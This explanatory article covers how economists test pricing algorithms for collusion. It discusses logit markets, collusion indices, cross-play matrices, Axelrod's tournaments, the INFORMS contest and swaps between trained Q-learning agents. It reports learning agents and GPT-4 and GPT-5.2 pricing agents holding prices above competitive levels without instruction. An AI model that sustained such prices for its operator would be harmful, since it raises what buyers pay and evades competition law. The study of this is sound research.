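# Testing many agent pairings for collusion: cross-play matrices, tournaments and mixed markets

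## How collusion is scored and what a table of pairings records

Algorithmic collusion occurs when pricing software keeps prices above the competitive level, usually without an agreement between the firms that run it. The software, or "agent", may be a small program that learns by trial and error or a large language model that follows instructions in plain English. Economists study the problem mostly in simulated markets, because firms seldom disclose how their pricing software works and collusion is hard to detect from prices alone.

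Most experiments with simulated markets use self-play, the simplest choice, in which an agent meets a copy of itself or the partner it learned alongside. But Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, observes that competing shops may buy their pricing tools from different vendors, who build on different models, and that this could make collusion either less or more likely. Agents with different habits might never settle on a common high price, or one agent that favours high prices might lead the others to raise theirs. Cross-play experiments, which pair agents from different training runs, algorithms or models, can show which of these happens. Their designs vary, but many share a pricing game, a score and a format for the results.

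### The pricing game

In each period of the game every firm sets a price at the same moment. Buyers respond, the firms collect their profits and see what everyone charged, and the next period begins. The products are similar but not identical, so a firm that charges slightly more than its rivals loses some of its buyers and keeps the rest. A standard formula called logit demand gives the quantity that firm $i$ sells when $n$ firms compete:

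$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{(a-p_j)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the firm's price and $a$ is the quality of its product. $\mu$ measures how different the products seem to buyers. The smaller it is, the more readily they switch to the cheapest firm. The last term in the denominator represents buying nothing. With a cost of $c$ per unit, the firm earns $(p_i - c)\,q_i$. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) set $a=2$, $c=1$, $\mu=0.25$ and $a_0=0$. Later experimenters have often kept those values, which makes their results easier to compare.

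Two prices serve as reference points. At the competitive price, also called the Nash price, no firm gains by changing its own price in a single round. The monopoly price maximizes the firms' joint profit. With two firms, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.92. With four firms, competition is stronger and a cartel has more to gain, so the two prices move apart, to 1.33 and 2.05. Each of the four firms earns 0.0815 at the competitive price and 0.2011 at the monopoly price.

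Those profits make the monopoly price attractive to the group, but in a single round a firm can gain by undercutting it. Lee calculates that if one of four firms cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at the monopoly level, its profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 and each rival's falls to 0.08. Repeated play can sustain high prices because rivals can respond to a cut in later periods.

### The collusion index and the price index

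Raw profits depend on the number of firms and on the demand parameters, so researchers rescale them. The collusion index is

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ is average profit per firm once behaviour has settled, $\pi^N$ is the competitive profit and $\pi^M$ the monopoly profit. Suppose four firms earn 0.17 each. They have gained 0.17 − 0.0815 = 0.0885 over the competitive profit, out of a possible 0.2011 − 0.0815 = 0.1196, and the index is 0.0885 / 0.1196, or about 0.74. The firms have captured roughly three quarters of the extra profit open to a perfect cartel.

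The trouble is that profit rises with price only up to the monopoly price. Past that point buyers give up and leave the market, and profit falls again. Every profit short of the maximum therefore fits two different common prices, one on each side of the monopoly price. For this reason Lee reports a price index next to the profit-based one. It has the same form, $(\bar{p} - p^N)/(p^M - p^N)$, with prices in place of profits. The demand formula gives these values when all four firms charge the same price:

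| Common price | Profit per firm | Collusion index | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.14 | 0.035 | −0.39 | −0.26 |
| 1.33 (competitive) | 0.082 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.74 | 0.170 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| 2.05 (monopoly) | 0.201 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.34 | 0.170 | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| 3.00 | 0.034 | −0.40 | 2.31 |

The top and bottom rows have almost the same profit-based collusion index, so anyone reading only that index would conclude that both markets are fiercely competitive. The firms in the top row are in a price war, but buyers in the bottom row pay far more than a cartel would charge. The bottom row's price of 3.00 is realistic, since some of Lee's language-model markets stayed at exactly that price.

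Authors also use the names loosely. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, compute their "collusion index" from prices. At a common price of 1.74, the two formulas give 0.57 and 0.74, so a gap of that size between two papers may come only from the choice of formula.

### High prices, punishments and agreements

A high index records an outcome but doesn't show why no firm undercuts the others, which could happen for quite different reasons.

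The firms may have agreed to keep prices high. Antitrust law mostly targets such agreements, and Calvano and colleagues point out that a policy aimed at explicit agreements would miss collusion that software learns without communicating. But firms can also keep prices high without an agreement, through a reward-and-punishment strategy. Each firm keeps its price high while the others do, cuts its price if another firm does, and later returns to the high price. If every firm expects this, undercutting loses more money than it earns. Many economists reserve the word "collusion" for prices sustained by such a strategy.

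Prices may also stay high because the agents have failed to discover that undercutting pays. Calvano and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak in which learning algorithms without memory held back output even more than algorithms with memory. An agent without memory cannot punish anyone, so punishment cannot have been the cause. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) calls this kind of collusion "spurious" and notes that the definition of algorithmic collusion is still in dispute. The broad definition, which counts any price held above the competitive level, is the practical one for comparing pairings because experimenters can measure prices and profits in every market. Under this definition, a high score alone is not evidence of a strategy, let alone an agreement.

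### Two self-play baselines

The experiment that set the pattern used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. A Q-learning agent keeps a table with one row for each situation it can face and one column for each price it can charge. In the two-firm game of Calvano and colleagues the situation is the pair of prices from the previous period. With 15 possible prices that makes 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds the agent's current estimate of the profit, present and future, that follows from charging that price in that situation. After every period the agent revises the one cell it has just used:

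$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\right]$$

The new estimate is a weighted average of the old one and a target. The target is the profit just earned, $\pi$, plus the highest estimate in the row for the next situation, $s'$, discounted by $\delta$ (0.95 in the experiment). The learning rate $\alpha$ is the weight on the target. The agent usually charges the price with the highest estimate in its row, but it sometimes explores by picking a price at random, and it does this less often over time. It starts with no information about demand or its rival.

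Calvano and colleagues put two such agents in the market and let them learn against each other until neither agent's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 periods. That typically took hundreds of thousands of periods, sometimes millions. They repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of settings. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, the average collusion index ranged from 0.70 to 0.90. It was 0.85 in the combination they studied most closely. With three firms it fell to 0.64, and with four to 0.56.

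To test for punishment directly, the experimenters waited until the agents had settled, then forced one to cut its price for a single period. The other agent responded by cutting its own price, and both usually returned to their earlier prices within about five to seven periods. In more than 95 percent of cases, the agent forced to cut its price ended up worse off for it. Agents that had no memory of past prices, or that gave little weight to future profit, earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. These results are consistent with a learned reward-and-punishment strategy, and that interpretation is a large part of why the paper mattered to competition authorities.

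Later studies have supported the finding of high prices better than the explanation that learned punishments sustain them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 new pairs in the same environment and found a price index of about 0.67 and the same drop and recovery after a forced price cut. But a forced price increase set off the same reaction, which is odd for a rule meant to deter undercutting. They also computed the most profitable departure from the settled prices, rather than testing a single cut, and found that it raised an agent's profit by 17.5 percent on average. Calvano and colleagues had reported much smaller missed gains, and about half of their runs ended in a state where neither agent could do better. Some of that gap may come from training, because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped most of their agents after a fixed two million steps and trained only five pairs under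 a rule like the original one. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a newer learning method in the same two-firm market and got results between the two. Learned punishments made a one-period departure unprofitable in 36 percent of his simulations. In the rest, a departure raised profit, but typically by only hundredths of a percent.

Q-learning experiments were limited as a warning about real markets, because no firm would wait through several hundred thousand price changes for its software to learn. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, removed that objection by giving the same two-firm market to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, around the turn of 2024. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of market history and its own notes from earlier periods, and had instructions to maximize long-run profit.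 The instructions did not mention collusion or indicate that the rival was a computer, and the agents could communicate only through their prices.

Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts, giving both firms the same prompt. Each run lasted 300 periods. Prices ended above the competitive level under both prompts. The first prompt repeated the importance of profit, and profits came close to the monopoly level while prices sometimes overshot it. The second mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually sells more units, and prices were clearly lower. The evidence for punishment is weaker than it is for Q-learning. When a rival changed its price by a dollar, agents on the first prompt tended to move theirs about 10 cents in the same direction in the next period. Agents on the second prompt moved theirs by 2 cents, which was only weakly distinguishable from zero.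 In a more direct test, Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and the agent then charged slightly more.

GPT-4 is long out of date, so in February 2026 the authors repeated the first prompt with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, a price index of about 0.7, but the average profit gives a collusion index of only 0.43. If both firms had charged 1.79 throughout, the demand formula would have put the collusion index near 0.9, so prices must have varied widely between runs, firms or periods, which the average price doesn't show. Average profit has a similar limitation because it can hide overpricing.

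### The cross-play matrix

Research on pairings grew out of a machine learning problem unrelated to prices. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that agents that learn together can overfit to each other. To measure this, they trained several pairs separately, swapped the partners and recorded every result in a table. In one simple game, an agent lost 34.2 percent of its reward when it played with a partner from another run that had learned in exactly the same way. Hu and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, used the term cross-play for such tests in a cooperative card game, and averaged the off-diagonal cells to get the cross-play score. One of their training methods produced agents that played well with their own partners but failed with partners from other runs.

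For pricing agents, a cross-play matrix has one row and one column per agent, and each cell holds the result when those two share a market. The diagonal cells hold the self-play results. The numbers below are invented, and each is the collusion index of a two-firm market:

| *Invented numbers* | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | **0.80** | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| **Agent B** | 0.10 | **0.70** | 0.20 |
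| **Agent C** | 0.75 | 0.20 | **0.30** |

Self-play results alone would lead a researcher to worry about A and B and overlook C. A and B score 0.80 and 0.70 in self-play but only 0.10 when paired with each other, perhaps because each settles at high prices by a routine that the other's moves disrupt. C looks fairly harmless in self-play, at 0.30, but reaches 0.75 when paired with A. The mixing effect is a pairing's actual result minus the average of its two members' self-play results. That average is 0.75 for A with B and 0.55 for A with C, so the mixing effects are −0.65 and +0.20.

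More self-play runs would not help either. If the diagonal stayed the same and the other cells were 0.85, 0.60 and 0.65, the average over mixed pairings would double from 0.35 to 0.70, but the self-play results would not change. Which average best describes a real market depends on how often each pairing occurs there.

Even a very large self-play experiment tests only a small fraction of the possible pairings. Calvano and colleagues' figure of 0.85 comes from 1,000 runs. If each run supplies one agent for the rows of the table and its partner for the columns, the full table has a million cells, and 0.85 is the average of the 1,000 on the diagonal.

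In an appendix, Fish and colleagues filled one off-diagonal cell by giving the two firms different prompts. Both firms still priced above the competitive level. The agent with the profit-focused prompt charged less than it had against its own copy but more than its new rival, which earned the higher profit. A single index for the whole market would hide the differences between the firms, so a table meant to show which agent a firm would want to deploy needs each firm's profit in every cell.

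## Round-robin tournaments, from Axelrod to pricing algorithms

A round robin is the simplest way to fill in a table of pairings, because every entry plays every other entry. With $n$ entries there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, plus $n$ more if each entry also plays a copy of itself, so seven entries need 28 matches when self-play is included. The organizer chooses how long each match lasts, since agents need time to learn about each other, and how many times to repeat it, since many agents make random choices. A scoring rule then turns the table into a ranking, usually by averaging the payoffs in each entry's row.

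These seemingly minor choices can decide who wins. The best-documented case is a pair of tournaments from around 1980 that did not involve pricing.

### Axelrod's two tournaments

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the version the tournaments used, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 points and the other gets none. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Pricing has a similar structure, in which setting a high price corresponds to cooperating and cutting the price corresponds to defecting.

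In *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1980) wanted to find out how to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma well. His entrants, mainly experts in game theory, submitted 14 programs, and he added one that chose at random. Each program played 200 moves against every other program and against a copy of itself, making 120 pairings. Axelrod ran the round robin five times, according to the review *Evolutionary games on graphs*. Entrants knew the match length and that total points would decide the ranking. Two programs that always cooperated would score 600 points each, compared with 200 each for two that always defected.

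Tit for Tat, the simplest of the 14 entries, won with an average score of 504. It cooperates on the first move and then copies its opponent's previous move.

Axelrod then ran a larger tournament, described in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), and Tit for Tat won again. The 62 entrants could study the results of the first tournament, and the random program brought the field to 63. This time the rules gave every move a 0.346 percent chance of being the last, so nobody knew when a match would end, which reduced the temptation to defect on the last moves. In practice Axelrod drew five match lengths in advance and used them for every pair, but the paper lists only four. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) inferred the missing length from the reported average, giving lengths of 63, 77, 151, 156 and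 308 moves.

Tit for Tat won both of Axelrod's tournaments even though it cannot outscore an opponent in a match. The two scores differ only because of moves on which one player defects alone, and each such move gains the defector five points on its opponent. Tit for Tat defects only when its opponent defected on the previous move, so it never defects more often than its opponent and finishes either level or five points behind. In the first tournament, it lost 595 to 600 to a program by Tideman and Chieruzzi. Those scores fit a match in which both programs cooperated for 198 moves, earning 594 points each, before Tideman and Chieruzzi's program defected twice. On those last two moves, Tit for Tat scored 0 and 1, and its opponent scored 5 and 1.

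Losing by five points matters little in a match that earns a program almost 600. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) reprinted the full score table of the first tournament and ranked the programs by wins as well as by points. Tit for Tat came first on points and last on wins. By the scores in that table, a program called Joss won most often, beating 12 of its 14 opponents, but it came 12th on points, with an average of 304. (The article credits the 12 wins to Feld, the program one row higher, but Feld's scores give it ten.) Joss beat Tit for Tat by 230 to 225, barely more than the 200 points each would have earned if both had always defected. Across all 15 programs, the rankings by points and by wins were essentially unrelated.

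### The winner depends on the pool

Tit for Tat also owed its success to the other entries. The top eight programs in the first tournament did not defect first, except near the end of a match, so they scored about 600 against one another. Their ranking depended on how they scored against the other seven programs, mostly the two that Axelrod called "kingmakers", Graaskamp and Downing. Tit for Tat scored 597 against each of them. No other top-eight program scored more than 433 against Graaskamp, and only Tideman and Chieruzzi's scored more than 309 against Downing.

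If the tournament is rerun from the score table without those two, Tit for Tat's average drops to 490 and it falls from first place to eighth. The seven programs that overtake it average between 504 and 515. They all took more points than Tit for Tat from the random program, which Tit for Tat cannot exploit.

Changing the tournament format has a similar effect. Rapoport and colleagues divided the 15 programs into three groups of five and sent the group winners to a final. They did this for all 756,756 ways of drawing the groups. Tit for Tat won 11 percent of these tournaments, while Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30 percent. Tit for Tat reached the final more often than any other program, but its opponents there were usually cooperative too, with no kingmaker to separate their scores.

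The original Fortran code for the entries in Axelrod's second tournament survives, and Knight and colleagues got it running again. They reran the tournament 25,000 times with the same programs and match lengths. Tit for Tat won about 63 percent of the reruns, and a program by Otto Borufsen won about 31 percent. Axelrod had published a single run, so Borufsen's program could easily have won with different random numbers.

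When Knight and colleagues added one to four newer programs to the original field, Tit for Tat remained the most frequent winner, with between 61 and 85 percent of the victories. The original field suited it because entrants had read about its first win, and many wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it. On average, the programs in the rerun cooperated on 75 percent of moves. In a much larger field of 272 programs, the best of the original entries was Borufsen's, which came 16th. Even in the original field, a 1 percent chance that a move would flip by accident pushed Tit for Tat out of the top ten.

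One response is to test strategies in many different pools. For *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) drew 11,400 random selections of 3 to 195 strategies from a library of 195. Each selection played four tournaments, which differed in whether moves could flip by accident and whether the match length was fixed. No strategy did well in all four formats, and Tit for Tat missed the top 15 in every one.

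Random draws protect against an odd selection from the library, but they can't correct for what the library contains. In the format closest to Axelrod's, developers had used machine learning to train ten of the top 15 strategies against other strategies from the same library. Those ten might not have ranked so high with a different library.

Likewise, a collusion figure for a pricing agent means little without a list of the agents it was tested against and a reason for choosing them.

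### Joint outcomes in place of rankings

A tournament ranks entries by what each one earns, averaged across its opponents. That average discards how each pair did together, which a researcher studying collusion needs to know because buyers are worse off when both sellers keep their prices high, whichever seller earns more.

Axelrod's first score table covers every pairing, including each program with itself, so it can serve as a cross-play matrix. On a scale like that of the collusion index, where 200 points per player (constant defection) is 0 and 600 points (constant cooperation) is 1, the 15 self-play matches average 0.70 and the 105 mixed matches average 0.51. Self-play overstated how well the programs cooperated in general, but it greatly understated cooperation in some pairings. Two copies of Downing scored 202 points each (about 0.01), so testing Downing only against itself would have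 suggested that it couldn't cooperate. But when Downing played Tit for Tat, both scored 597 (0.99).

### The INFORMS pricing challenge

*Dynamic Pricing and Learning with Competition* (van de Geer, den Boer and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest for pricing algorithms that eight teams entered at a 2017 conference of INFORMS, a professional society for operations research. Each program received every seller's past prices but only its own sales, and had to learn about demand during the contest. Some simulated customers always bought from the cheapest seller, others were loyal to one seller, and the rest chose by a version of the logit rule.

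In each simulation, the eight programs first competed in two-seller markets, covering all 28 pairings with no self-play, and then all eight competed in one market. Every market lasted 1,000 periods, and the organizers ran 5,000 simulations with newly drawn demand. Half of a program's score was its share of all revenue in the two-seller markets, and the other half was its share of revenue in the eight-seller market.

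LOGIT, which fitted a model of customer choice and often charged the lowest price, won overall. It came first in the eight-seller market and third in the two-seller markets. Results in the two-seller markets were a poor predictor of results in the larger one. OLS, which did not use its rivals' prices, nearly topped the two-seller ranking but came last when all eight competed, partly because each seller has far fewer loyal customers when there are eight. The pairings also produced no consistent order. LOGIT earned more than OLS when the two met, OLS earned more than ML (a program that switched between several machine learning models), and ML earned more than LOGIT.

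One program, WLS, earned more than its rival in every two-seller market it entered. It did not try to maximize its own revenue. It maximized the difference between its revenue and that of its best-earning competitor. The table gives average revenue per period in its seven pairings:

| Rival of WLS | WLS | Rival | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOGIT | 153 | 96 | 249 |
| GREEDY | 140 | 123 | 263 |
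| B-BUCKET | 234 | 175 | 409 |
| B-MODEL | 219 | 218 | 437 |
| ML | 317 | 186 | 503 |
| OLS | 257 | 249 | 506 |
| B-GRID | 361 | 181 | 542 |

WLS earned more than its opponent in every row, but the pairs' combined earnings differ by a factor of more than two. With LOGIT, it drove prices so low that the pair earned less than any other in the contest. With B-GRID, it formed one of the highest-earning pairs, just behind B-GRID and GREEDY, which together earned 547.

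These totals can't be used as a collusion index without the competitive and monopoly revenues for the same markets, which would show where 542 lies between them. B-GRID's result can also be explained without collusion. It chose from only ten prices, the multiples of 10 from 10 to 100, so it could never charge less than 10, and its average price stayed around 20 against every rival. Its rivals therefore faced little pressure to cut their own prices, and neither program needed a strategy for keeping prices up. Because no program played against its own copy, the results also lack a self-play baseline from which to calculate a mixing effect.

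The scoring rule may also have influenced the entries. In the eight-seller market, scores depended only on revenue share. If all eight sellers had doubled their revenue by raising prices together, nobody's score would have changed, whereas taking revenue from a rival always helped. Axelrod's tournaments scored each program on its own points, so two programs that cooperated both gained on the rest of the field. The INFORMS entrants therefore had reason to be more aggressive, and some were, including OLS, which set its price to zero in about 1 percent of periods purely to confuse its competitors. A firm that wants profit would have less use for such tricks, so contest entries may understate how readily commercial pricing software would sustain high prices.

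### Seven learning algorithms in one market

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) ran a round robin that focused on the joint outcome. They mainly study language models, and use the round robin to show how older learning algorithms behave in the same market.

Price competition is stronger in that market than in the one with differentiated products, because the two firms sell identical goods and all 1,000 units of demand go to whichever firm charges less. If their prices are equal, they split the demand. Each unit costs 0.10 to supply and no buyer will pay more than 0.36, which is therefore the monopoly price. The firms choose from 21 prices spaced 0.013 apart.

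Because prices move in steps, 0.100, 0.113 and 0.126 all count as competitive. If both firms charge 0.126, each sells 500 units at a margin of 0.026 and earns 13. A firm that cuts its price to 0.113 sells all 1,000 units at a margin of 0.013 and still earns 13. If both charge 0.139, one step higher, each earns 19.5, but either could earn 26 by cutting its price to 0.126.

The price index is 0 when price equals cost and 1 at the price ceiling of 0.36. Competitive prices lie between 0 and 0.10. Sales stay constant up to the ceiling, so the index also measures joint profit, whereas in the logit market the price and profit indices diverge.

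The seven algorithms differ in what they learn from and in how they choose:

| Algorithm | Learns from | How it chooses a price |
|---|---|---|
| UCB (upper confidence bound) | Its own profit | Takes the price with the best average profit so far, after adding a bonus for prices it has seldom tried |
| Exp3 | Its own profit | Draws a price at random, with higher odds for prices that have paid well |
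| BM-RM | Its own profit | Combines 21 learners similar to Exp3, so that it would not have gained by consistently replacing one price with another |
| PPO (proximal policy optimization) | Its own profit and recent prices, including its rival's | Adjusts a pricing policy in small steps to raise total profit over time |
| FTRL (follow the regularized leader) | The profit that every price would have earned | Favours the prices with the highest totals |
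| Full-information regret matching | The profit that every price would have earned | Moves toward prices that would have beaten its actual choices |
| Weighted fictitious play | Its rival's recent prices | Forecasts the rival's next price and picks the most profitable reply |

The last three use what economists call full information. Once a firm knows its rival's price in this market, it can work out what it would have earned at each of the 21 prices. UCB, Exp3 and BM-RM learn only about the price they charged.

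Bichler and colleagues paired every algorithm with every other and with a copy of itself, which gave 28 markets. They ran each market with ten seeds for ten million periods and took the price from the last 250 periods. Prices ended at competitive levels in 25 of the markets. The exceptions were UCB against itself (price index 0.93), PPO against weighted fictitious play (0.46) and UCB against PPO (0.25).

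When both firms ran UCB, the price index was 0.93, close to the monopoly level, even though undercutting by a single step captures every customer in this market. In five of UCB's six markets with other algorithms, the index was 0.10 or less. Even if it was exactly 0.10 in all five, UCB's average over its six rivals is less than 0.13. A researcher who had tested UCB only against itself would naturally have concluded that it is a dangerous algorithm. The 0.93 would be the figure to worry about if competing sellers bought the same software.

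The way UCB works suggests why self-play is so different. After trying each price once, it always charges the price $a$ with the highest value of

$$\hat{\mu}_a + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_a}}$$

where $\hat{\mu}_a$ is the average profit from that price so far, $n_a$ is the number of times UCB has charged it, $t$ is the number of periods played and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The rule involves no deliberate randomness. Two copies with similar histories will therefore tend to try the same prices at about the same time. When they do, they split the market at every price, and the highest price looks best to both. Neither learns what it would earn by undercutting a rival that stays put. A different algorithm would not move in step with UCB and would soon expose the gain from a lower price.

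This explanation is an inference from the formula, but punishment is an unlikely alternative because UCB keeps no record of its rival's prices and so can't punish a cut. The copies also missed large gains. Together they earned about 243 per period, and Bichler and colleagues calculate that the gains each firm could have made by switching to its best single price, with its rival's behaviour held fixed, add up to 217.

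Self-play testing makes the opposite error with PPO. PPO and weighted fictitious play each ended at competitive prices against their own copies, so self-play tests would have cleared both, but together they reached 0.46. Since neither scored above 0.10 in self-play, the mixing effect is at least +0.36. Weighted fictitious play may be partly responsible because a rival can easily influence its prices. It replies to its forecast of the rival's price, so a rival whose objective includes future profit could charge a high price for a while to keep both the forecast and the reply high. Checking whether PPO learned to do this would take a separate test, such as the forced price cut that Calvano and colleagues used.

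Match length affects these results more than it did in Axelrod's tournaments, because the algorithms are still learning for most of the match. Markets with two full-information algorithms became competitive within 10,000 periods. Those with one took about 50,000 periods at the median, and those with none took about 640,000. Two copies of BM-RM took about four million. A contest of 1,000 periods, like the INFORMS challenge, would have ended long before most of these markets settled, and any high prices it found could have been due to slow learning. The outcome after ten million periods shows where the algorithms end up, but few sellers would wait that long.

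The count of 25 competitive markets out of 28 is also specific to the algorithms and market tested. Bichler and colleagues gave each algorithm one fixed configuration, with exploration that fades over time, and other settings of PPO or UCB might behave differently. They didn't include Q-learning among their seven algorithms or use the differentiated market in which Calvano and colleagues found high prices. So the round robin doesn't contradict the earlier results, and it can't show how often the seven algorithms would keep prices high in that market, where price competition is weaker.

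In all 28 markets, the two algorithms started from scratch and learned against each other throughout. UCB and PPO, for example, had ten million periods to adapt to each other before anyone measured the price. This kind of round robin therefore does not test what happens when a seller installs already trained software that then faces rivals it has not trained against.

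## Swapping partners between separate training runs

Firms have good reason to train pricing software in simulation before they install it. Q-learning agents often need a million periods or more to settle, and they charge random prices for much of that time, which can be expensive in a real market. But a firm can't simulate a competitor's software that it has never seen, so it has to train its agent against a stand-in, usually a second copy of the same learning program. The agent faces its real rival only after installation.

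In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021) trained pairs of Q-learning agents in separate runs, then put agents from different runs into a new market together. This is a form of cross-play, which Hu and colleagues had used as an easy check on zero-shot coordination, the ability to cooperate with an unfamiliar partner without practice. Hu and colleagues wanted their agents to cooperate, so a failed pairing counted against the training method, but buyers benefit when pricing agents fail to coordinate.

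### Trained agents meet strangers

Eschenbaum and colleagues used the two-firm logit market of Calvano and colleagues, but with 20 possible prices instead of 15. They trained pairs at eight cost levels, from 1.0 to 1.7 per unit, with 250 runs at each level. Product quality rose by the same amount as cost, so the competitive and monopoly profits were the same at every level. Training took more than two million periods on average.

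With their training partners, the agents reached an average collusion index between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on the cost level. The price menu, which ran from about 1.36 to 2.74 at every cost level, accounted for some of that index. At a cost of 1.0, the competitive price is 1.47, so almost every price on the menu was above it. Two firms pricing at random would have earned more than the competitive profit. At costs of 1.3 and above, random pricing earned less than competitive pricing, so the high scores there are more informative.

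The experimenters then froze the agents. A frozen agent no longer experiments or updates its table. It looks up the previous period's two prices and charges whatever price the table rates highest. Each new market started from random prices and paired agents from two runs that had differed only in their seeds. (To save computation, the experimenters matched runs by session number and left most of the possible pairings untested.)

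On average, the collusion index fell to about zero, the competitive level. Running the markets for longer did not raise it, because frozen agents always respond to the same pair of prices in the same way. With 20 prices there are only 400 possible pairs, so the market must start repeating itself within 400 periods. The first measurement covered 1,000 periods, so a market that had not reached high prices by then never would.

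In a second test, the new rival also had a different cost from the training partner. The index fell by 72 percent on average, which implies a drop from about 0.80 in training to about 0.22. A new partner with the same cost had already brought the index down to about zero, so the difference in costs did not lower it further. The breakdown was worst when the two costs were close together. The higher scores came mainly from large profits for the firm with the lower cost, so the remaining 0.22 does not indicate shared success.

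Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the swap in the original 15-price market. They drew 2,000 random matchings from their 1,024 trained pairs and ran each from all 225 possible starting points. The price index averaged 0.669 with training partners and 0.134 with partners from other runs, a mixing effect of about −0.54. The swapped agents' average was also well below the roughly 0.50 that two firms would score by picking prices at random from this menu. In 7.4 percent of the matchings, prices ended below the competitive level. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, also found that separately trained Q-learning agents could earn less than the competitive profit when paired without further learning.

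### Same price, incompatible responses

Some of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's matchings brought together agents whose original pairs had settled at the same price. Those matchings scored 0.138, almost the same as the rest, which suggests that the scores were not due to agents having learned different prices and failing to agree on one.

A market with only two prices, high and low, shows how agents that agree on a price can still fail together. Suppose there are two kinds of agent, and both charge the high price whenever the two firms' previous prices matched. They differ only in what they do when the previous prices did not match. A "repeater" charges its own previous price again, and a "copier" charges its rival's previous price. (The two rules come from den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, who did not give them names and used them to make a different point.)

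Suppose one training run produces a repeater as firm 1 and a copier as firm 2, and another run produces the reverse. Both pairs settle at the high price. If an experimenter takes firm 1 from one run and firm 2 from the other, the new market has either two repeaters or two copiers. The table shows what follows when firm 1 cuts its price once:

| Prices of firms 1 and 2 | Repeater and copier | Two repeaters | Two copiers |
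|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | High, high | High, high | High, high |
| Firm 1 cuts its price | Low, high | Low, high | Low, high |
| One period later | Low, low | Low, high | High, low |
| Two periods later | High, high | Low, high | Low, high |
| From then on | High, high | Low, high | The firms keep trading places |

The repeater and the copier recover in two periods. Two repeaters keep charging different prices, and two copiers swap prices forever. If the high price is the monopoly price of the standard market and the low price is the competitive one, the two pairs that don't recover earn an average of about 0.243 per firm, which is a collusion index of 0.17, compared with 1 for the pairs as trained.

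Eschenbaum and colleagues drew diagrams of the same process for their trained agents. Each diagram has one dot for every possible pair of previous prices, and an arrow from each dot to the pair the two agents would charge next. From any starting dot, the arrows eventually lead either to a dot that points back to itself, where prices stay constant, or to a loop of dots, where prices cycle.

The experimenters compared two training pairs that had settled at the same high price. In one pair, every path led to that price. In the other, some paths ended at different stable prices or in cycles, so some disturbances could have ended the high prices even between training partners. When the experimenters combined an agent from one pair with an agent from the other, the new pairings had several possible end points, and they reported that none was the high price both pairs had reached in training.

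A market that starts exactly at the shared high price is an exception. Both agents had learned to respond to that pair of prices by charging the same price again, so they would stay there until something disturbed them, as two repeaters do. The swap removed the paths that led back to the high price from other prices, and a market that starts from random prices needs those paths to reach it.

Training leaves these responses largely to chance. As exploration fades, a pair of agents visits only a narrow range of prices around the one it is settling on. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the table cells for other situations keep their starting values or reflect a handful of tries. The agents have little reason to correct odd responses in those cells because their own partner rarely takes them there, but a new partner does almost at once. Each agent has fitted its behaviour to one partner's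 habits and has not learned anything that works more generally, which machine learning researchers call overfitting.

### Agents that cannot see their rivals

Eschenbaum and colleagues then asked whether firms could design agents whose prices would stay high after a change of partner. They suspected that the agents were learning overly specific responses because the agents could distinguish so many situations. So they repeated the training with agents that saw only their own previous price, which reduced the number of situations from 400 to 20.

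These agents reached high scores at some cost levels, mainly the higher ones, and scored almost the same with new partners as in training. Those that kept learning in the new market did worse than those whose learning was turned off.

Their success with new partners follows almost directly from the design. A frozen agent that sees only its own previous price sets the same sequence of prices whatever its rival does, so a new partner can't disrupt it. The experiment did show that two such agents can learn to set high prices, at least at some cost levels.

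This counts as collusion under the broad definition because buyers pay more than they would under competition, but it doesn't fit the narrower definition based on punishment. The agents can't respond to price cuts because they can't see them, so a rival with better information could undercut them in every period without retaliation. Eschenbaum and colleagues tested the agents only against partners with the same restriction, which could not deliberately exploit this weakness.

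They concluded that if firms want high prices to last after their software is installed, they may need to coordinate on its design, for example on what it can observe. Such an agreement between rivals would leave more evidence for competition authorities to find than two programs that happen to learn high prices together.

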